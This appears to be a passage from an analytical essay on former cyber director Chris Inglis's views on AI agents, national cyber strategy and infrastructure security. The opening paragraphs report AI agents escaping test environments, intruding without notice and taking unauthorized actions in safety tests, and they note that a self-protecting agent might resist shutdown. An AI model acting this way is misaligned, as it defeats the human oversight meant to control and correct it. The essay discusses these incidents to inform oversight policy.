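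The speed supports Mandia's case. OpenAI's failure to notice is a problem for Inglis, because a human on the loop has to see what an agent is doing to step in. If the Reuters report is right, one of the companies best equipped to watch an AI agent missed a serious intrusion by its own agent. But the test was unusual, and a defensive agent with a narrow task and little access would have fewer chances to go wrong.

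Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA, told Axios that security leaders should know whether they can spot an AI operating inside their network and whether they can shut it down fast. Andrew Jones of Adaptive Security recommended limiting what internal agents can reach and logging what they do. Following this advice would give a human on the loop real means to oversee the AI. Starks (2026) reports in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* that Sean Cairncross, the current National Cyber Director, has also urged chief executives to monitor their agents.

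In Riyadh, Inglis said he was "very nervous" about AI that is completely independent of human beings, but added that "no one that I know is talking about" making it so. That may have been true of the people he knew, but the intrusion makes the remark less reassuring. OpenAI's agents acted outside their supervisors' control for a while without anyone at the company needing to propose that they be independent.

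Inglis discussed this kind of incident at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. According to Slashdot's *'Asimov Was Right' About Rules For Robots, Says Ex-US Cyber Director*, which summarizes an interview in The Register, he cited agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had escaped their test environments. The OpenAI case was presumably the Hugging Face incident. He said he worried less about whether AI is sentient than about agents that "get to choose what and where they do something", and about what rules they do it under.

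Antipov (2026), in *Азимов был прав* ("Asimov Was Right"), gives a fuller second-hand account in Russian. Inglis compared an autonomous AI to a dog told to catch rabbits in a yard with the gate left open. The dog keeps chasing because nobody told it to stay in the yard. He thought the combination of autonomy and persistence was especially risky. The comparison fits the Anthropic and Meta cases well, since testers there had mistakenly left an internet connection open. Antipov also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, about 8 percent, after giving agents internet access and switching off some safeguards.

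### Asimov's laws as a model

Inglis's remedy, which he recommended in Riyadh, is to give AI the priorities that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots: avoid harming humans, then obey them, then protect themselves. By August 2026, according to Slashdot, he had replaced self-protection with performing the task, and he complained that developers build AI to obey and serve but often leave the protection of humans implied. Dropping self-protection is sensible because a supervisor may need to shut an agent down, and an agent that protects itself might resist.

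However, Asimov's laws are an odd model for safety. Brookings argues that they are a plot device, and that the stories are nearly always about robots that go astray while following them. In one story, the robots obey the laws but have a particular definition of "human". SiliconANGLE (2026) also calls the laws intentionally flawed, but finds them useful for thinking about how to constrain AI agents.

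A defensive agent would run into this problem quickly. Suppose an agent with a strict rule against harming people finds an intruder on a hospital computer. Disconnecting the computer might stop a patient's treatment, but leaving it connected might let the intruder shut down the whole ward. The rule doesn't help unless the agent knows what the computer does and how likely each outcome is, which the hospital's staff may know better.

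## What Inglis's views mean for national strategy and critical infrastructure

Inglis's ideas came closest to becoming national policy in the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023), which his office drafted. Its goal was a digital world in which "it is costlier to attack systems than defend them", meaning that the offense-defense balance favors defenders. The drafters hoped to achieve this by changing who is responsible for security and by rewarding long-term investment in it.

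### Moving the burden off users

Inglis had argued for this a year earlier in Foreign Affairs' *The Cyber Social Contract* (2022), written with his strategy adviser, Harry Krejsa. They objected, as he did in speeches, that suppliers pass risk on to users, and wrote that individuals, small businesses and local governments carried "absurd levels of risk". They wanted governments and large firms to take on some of that risk. The Washington Times (2022) quotes their view that "market forces alone are insufficient" and reports that they proposed new government standards.

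The strategy follows the same reasoning. The White House wrote that one person's outdated password or careless click should not have consequences for national security. It placed responsibility on the companies that own and operate important systems and on the suppliers that build them. The government would protect its own networks and make sure that private companies protected theirs, above all those operating critical infrastructure such as power, water, hospitals and communications.

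Suppose 2,000 water utilities use the same control software, and a flaw in it costs each of them $1,000 in staff time to patch. Patching them all would cost $2 million, and some utilities would patch late or never. If the supplier could have found the flaw for $50,000 before selling the software, the combined saving would have been $1.95 million. But the supplier would have paid the $50,000 and saved little or nothing, so it has little reason to look unless customers or the law require it. AI that finds flaws cheaply strengthens the economic case for moving the burden from users to suppliers, because one search by the supplier can replace thousands of hurried repairs. Moving the burden doesn't help with old equipment whose supplier has gone out of business.

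The strategy's survey of emerging trends covers AI in a single sentence, which warns that AI systems can surprise even their creators and so make the technology that relies on them riskier. The survey does not discuss what attackers might do with AI.

### The hammer and the anvil

Better security deters many criminals but not a determined state, so Inglis also wants the United States to be able to hit back. He explained how the two fit together in "The Hammer and the Anvil", an episode of *Cyber Focus* released on January 13, 2026. The podcast is produced by the McCrary Institute, Auburn University's center for cybersecurity and infrastructure. "Any hammer needs an anvil, and any anvil is useless without a hammer," he said, according to Kauffman. The hammer is presumably the ability to impose consequences, and the anvil is resilience. An opponent that expects both to fail and to suffer for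 trying has two reasons not to attack.

The offensive half includes "defend forward", the practice of working inside foreign networks to disrupt attacks before they reach American ones. A 2018 presidential memorandum made this easier by letting the president delegate more decisions, mostly to the military's Cyber Command. Inglis considers the practice defensive because the alternative is to wait for the attack.

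He also said that spying and military action in cyberspace are "about 90% the same", although American law treats them separately. Someone who wants to copy files from a server and someone who wants to disable it both have to break in, stay hidden and learn how the server works. Inglis concludes that the government should integrate the two better. But the overlap also means that a country that finds American hackers in its power grid can't easily tell whether they are there to spy or to attack, which adds to the danger of mistaken escalation.

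Inglis suggested that American restraint before 2017 may itself have been "escalatory", and he pointed to WannaCry and NotPetya, two disruptive attacks that spread across borders that year. This evidence is weak because NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine that spilled over into other countries, and it isn't clear that a more aggressive United States would have prevented it.

AI is absent from the episode's published topics and quotes and from Kauffman's account, though it may have come up in passing.

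The conversation drew on *U.S. Cyber Policy: Offense, Deterrence, and Strategic Competition*, a report the institute released in December 2025. *McCrary Institute releases paper encouraging a thoughtful strategy for more offensive cyber* (Dillon, 2026) lists Inglis as one of four co-chairs of the task force that wrote the report. Inglis called the report "an essential foundation" for understanding the country's experience with cyber operations, which praises its account of that history more than it supports any particular proposal.

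Frank Cilluffo, the institute's director and another co-chair, presented the argument to Congress on the day the podcast came out. In *Testimony of Frank Cilluffo* (2026), he said that offense alone cannot protect the country, but that "we cannot firewall our way out of this problem" either. He wanted clearer legal limits on what companies may do to detect intruders in their own networks and eject them. He also said AI is improving adversaries' methods and shortening the time before an attack has effects in the real world. That is Cilluffo's view, and his work with Inglis on the same report does not show that Inglis shares it.

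*The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues that American cyber operations cannot stop or substantially reduce China's campaigns, and that adding offense while cutting defense will leave the country more vulnerable. Inglis could accept the second point, because offense without adequate defense is a hammer without an anvil. The first point contradicts him, and Cilluffo's testimony gives it some support. Cilluffo described China as steadily expanding its hacking over the past decade and seeking lasting access to American infrastructure, even though the United States has practiced defend forward since 2018. However, nobody knows how much further China would have gone without that policy.

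Even a successful offensive policy would not make defense less urgent. At the hearing where Cilluffo testified, Drew Bagley of the security company CrowdStrike said that homeowners should still lock their doors during a police crackdown. He added that more offensive action should lead to a greater focus on defense.

### The information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, whose legal protections cover antitrust claims, had just expired when Inglis spoke in Riyadh. He told The Cipher Brief that he had heard nobody dispute its usefulness and that "we ran out of time".

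Congress has since renewed the law only for short periods, in bills that keep the government running, and has let it lapse a second time, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The current extension ends on December 11, 2026, six days after Anthropic and OpenAI's announcement about cryptography. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

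Senator Rand Paul, rather than a lack of time, turned out to be the main obstacle to the law's long-term renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, is blocking it because he wants to add a provision that would stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. That provision has little to do with sharing the signs of an attack. Inglis was therefore largely right that the law's usefulness is not in dispute, but that hasn't been enough to get it renewed.

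His prediction that companies would keep sharing anyway has held up fairly well. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. This matters for collective defense because the companies that already share probably have experienced security staff and lawyers, and those discouraged from starting may need help most. The FBI's cyber chief has also worried that companies share too little, according to a headline by Starks.

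AI makes delays in sharing threat information more harmful. If attackers can produce an exploit within hours, a warning that a company's lawyers take a week to review may arrive too late. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators made a similar case to Congress in November. Daniel would like Congress to extend the law unchanged for a few years and use that time to update it for AI. He thinks its definitions already cover much of what companies need to share, but he would add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one.

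### Which systems are most exposed

When Axios asked seven former officials and other experts in February 2026 what a major AI-enabled attack would look like, several pointed to water and electricity. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, fears that AI will help attackers burrow into power systems faster, cut the power and perhaps disable the backups. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, described someone asking an AI model to identify vulnerable hospitals, then trying to knock them offline. Kevin Mandia listed utilities, communications, health care and logistics, but he expects a major attack to hit only one industry or a few targets, because attackers would not want to use up their best tools on everything at once. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was sure that an attack of unprecedented scale would come, though he couldn't say whether it would take one year or five.

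These are informed guesses, and they call for different defenses. Panetta's scenario is the hardest for Inglis's approach to handle because the attacker targets the means of recovery, which resilience depends on. A utility would need backups that an intruder cannot reach from the main network, or staff who can run the equipment by hand.

Sulmeyer's scenario illustrates Jen Easterly's point that AI scales up existing weaknesses, among which she includes brittle systems and automation that people trust too much. If she is right, much of the preparation for AI is work that operators should have done years ago. But greater scale can still change who is in danger. A small hospital with poor security used to be fairly safe if no capable attacker had time to look for it, and an AI system that can check thousands of hospitals removes that protection.

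The damage may also spread from one sector to another. Madison Horn, an infrastructure security adviser, said on the McCrary Institute podcast that water needs electricity, electricity needs telecommunications, and health care needs all three. A well-defended hospital can therefore lose its water because the local utility had nobody to install a patch.

Kemba Walden, a former acting National Cyber Director, argued in April 2026 that the poorest operators are the hardest to protect (*Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ AI can hack nearly anything and we aren’t ready*, Walden 2026). Large companies, she wrote, can update their systems more easily than the underfunded state and local agencies that run some water and power services. She said years of postponed upgrades are now "coming due".

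Walden called for partnerships and incentives that would direct investment to these agencies, but she did not say how much they need or who should provide it. She is president of the Paladin Global Institute, which shares its name with the investment firm that Inglis advises, so her preference for investment deserves the same caution as his advice. Federal officials also complain of underfunding, so her description of the problem doesn't depend on that preference.

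### Who pays for old equipment

Sean Cairncross has made that complaint himself. He said on September 10, 2026 that AI had "dragged to the surface" decades-old problems, which he blamed on a lack of money and attention for basic security. He also said that the United States and its allies are "buying time for our systems to become more secure", and that a country that falls behind will find it much harder to catch up.

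His plan for using the time relies heavily on technology. Starks reports that later that month he told a telecommunications industry event that the government was working with infrastructure operators to use AI models for security as quickly as possible. He also wanted incentives to replace aging systems that their makers no longer support. Inglis would probably welcome both measures, but he puts roles and responsibilities first and technology last. A water utility can use an AI model to find out that its control system is unsafe, but it still needs money for a new one and somebody to install it.

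Federal policy in 2026 doesn't clearly supply either. The administration's cyber strategy is four pages long and does not discuss how to match resources to its goals, according to *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The CFR article adds that the administration is rolling back security requirements for infrastructure operators.

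The main objection to Inglis's approach, that cooperation will not pay for equipment or staff, is partly right. Suppose a town's water utility has 3,000 customers and needs a control system that costs $600,000, or $200 per customer. A city utility with 300,000 customers might pay ten times as much for a larger system, or only $20 per customer. A security specialist who costs $150,000 a year would add $50 a year to each customer's bill in the town, or $2.50 if twenty towns of the same size shared the specialist. Collective defense can therefore make expertise much cheaper, but each town still needs its own control system.

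The electricity industry is an example of extensive sharing. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents power companies, told the McCrary podcast that the companies compete in some ways but not on security or recovery. They help one another restore service after storms, through a system that began as agreements between pairs of companies and is now national. But power companies have had years of practice with storms, and a small water utility may have no similar network to call.

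Inglis's record supports government standards, which are a better answer than the voluntary cooperation he trusted in Riyadh. His 2022 essay called for them, and the 2023 strategy was blunter. It stated that voluntary measures had helped but that the lack of mandatory ones had led to "inadequate and inconsistent outcomes". It also raised the concern that some companies were competing to spend less on security than their rivals. Mandatory rules remove the advantage of spending less because they bind every company.

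Aaronson accepts regulation as a foundation but doubts that it can do more. If the government requires a 10-foot fence, he said, the adversary brings a 12-foot ladder. The drafters had tried to allow for this by favoring rules that specify results and that regulators can adapt as attackers change their methods. It is unclear whether regulators can adapt quickly enough to keep up with AI. Even so, basic security requirements would stop some of the criminals who now get in easily, and would make a utility less attractive to an AI system searching for easy targets.

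The strategy also acknowledges that complying with regulation costs money. It suggests that regulators let some operators recover the expense through the rates they charge, or that governments help through the tax system, and it recognizes that some industries could not spend more without such help. The framework is sensible but lacks a budget, and Inglis has not publicly proposed one for small utilities. It may also be slow. The strategy envisages replacing the federal government's own outdated systems within a decade, while American AI companies may be only months ahead of their rivals.

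Until the money arrives, a utility can disconnect its most dangerous equipment from the internet and practice running it by hand, which costs far less than replacing it. A strict mandate without funding would force the town in the example to find $200 per customer or break the law.
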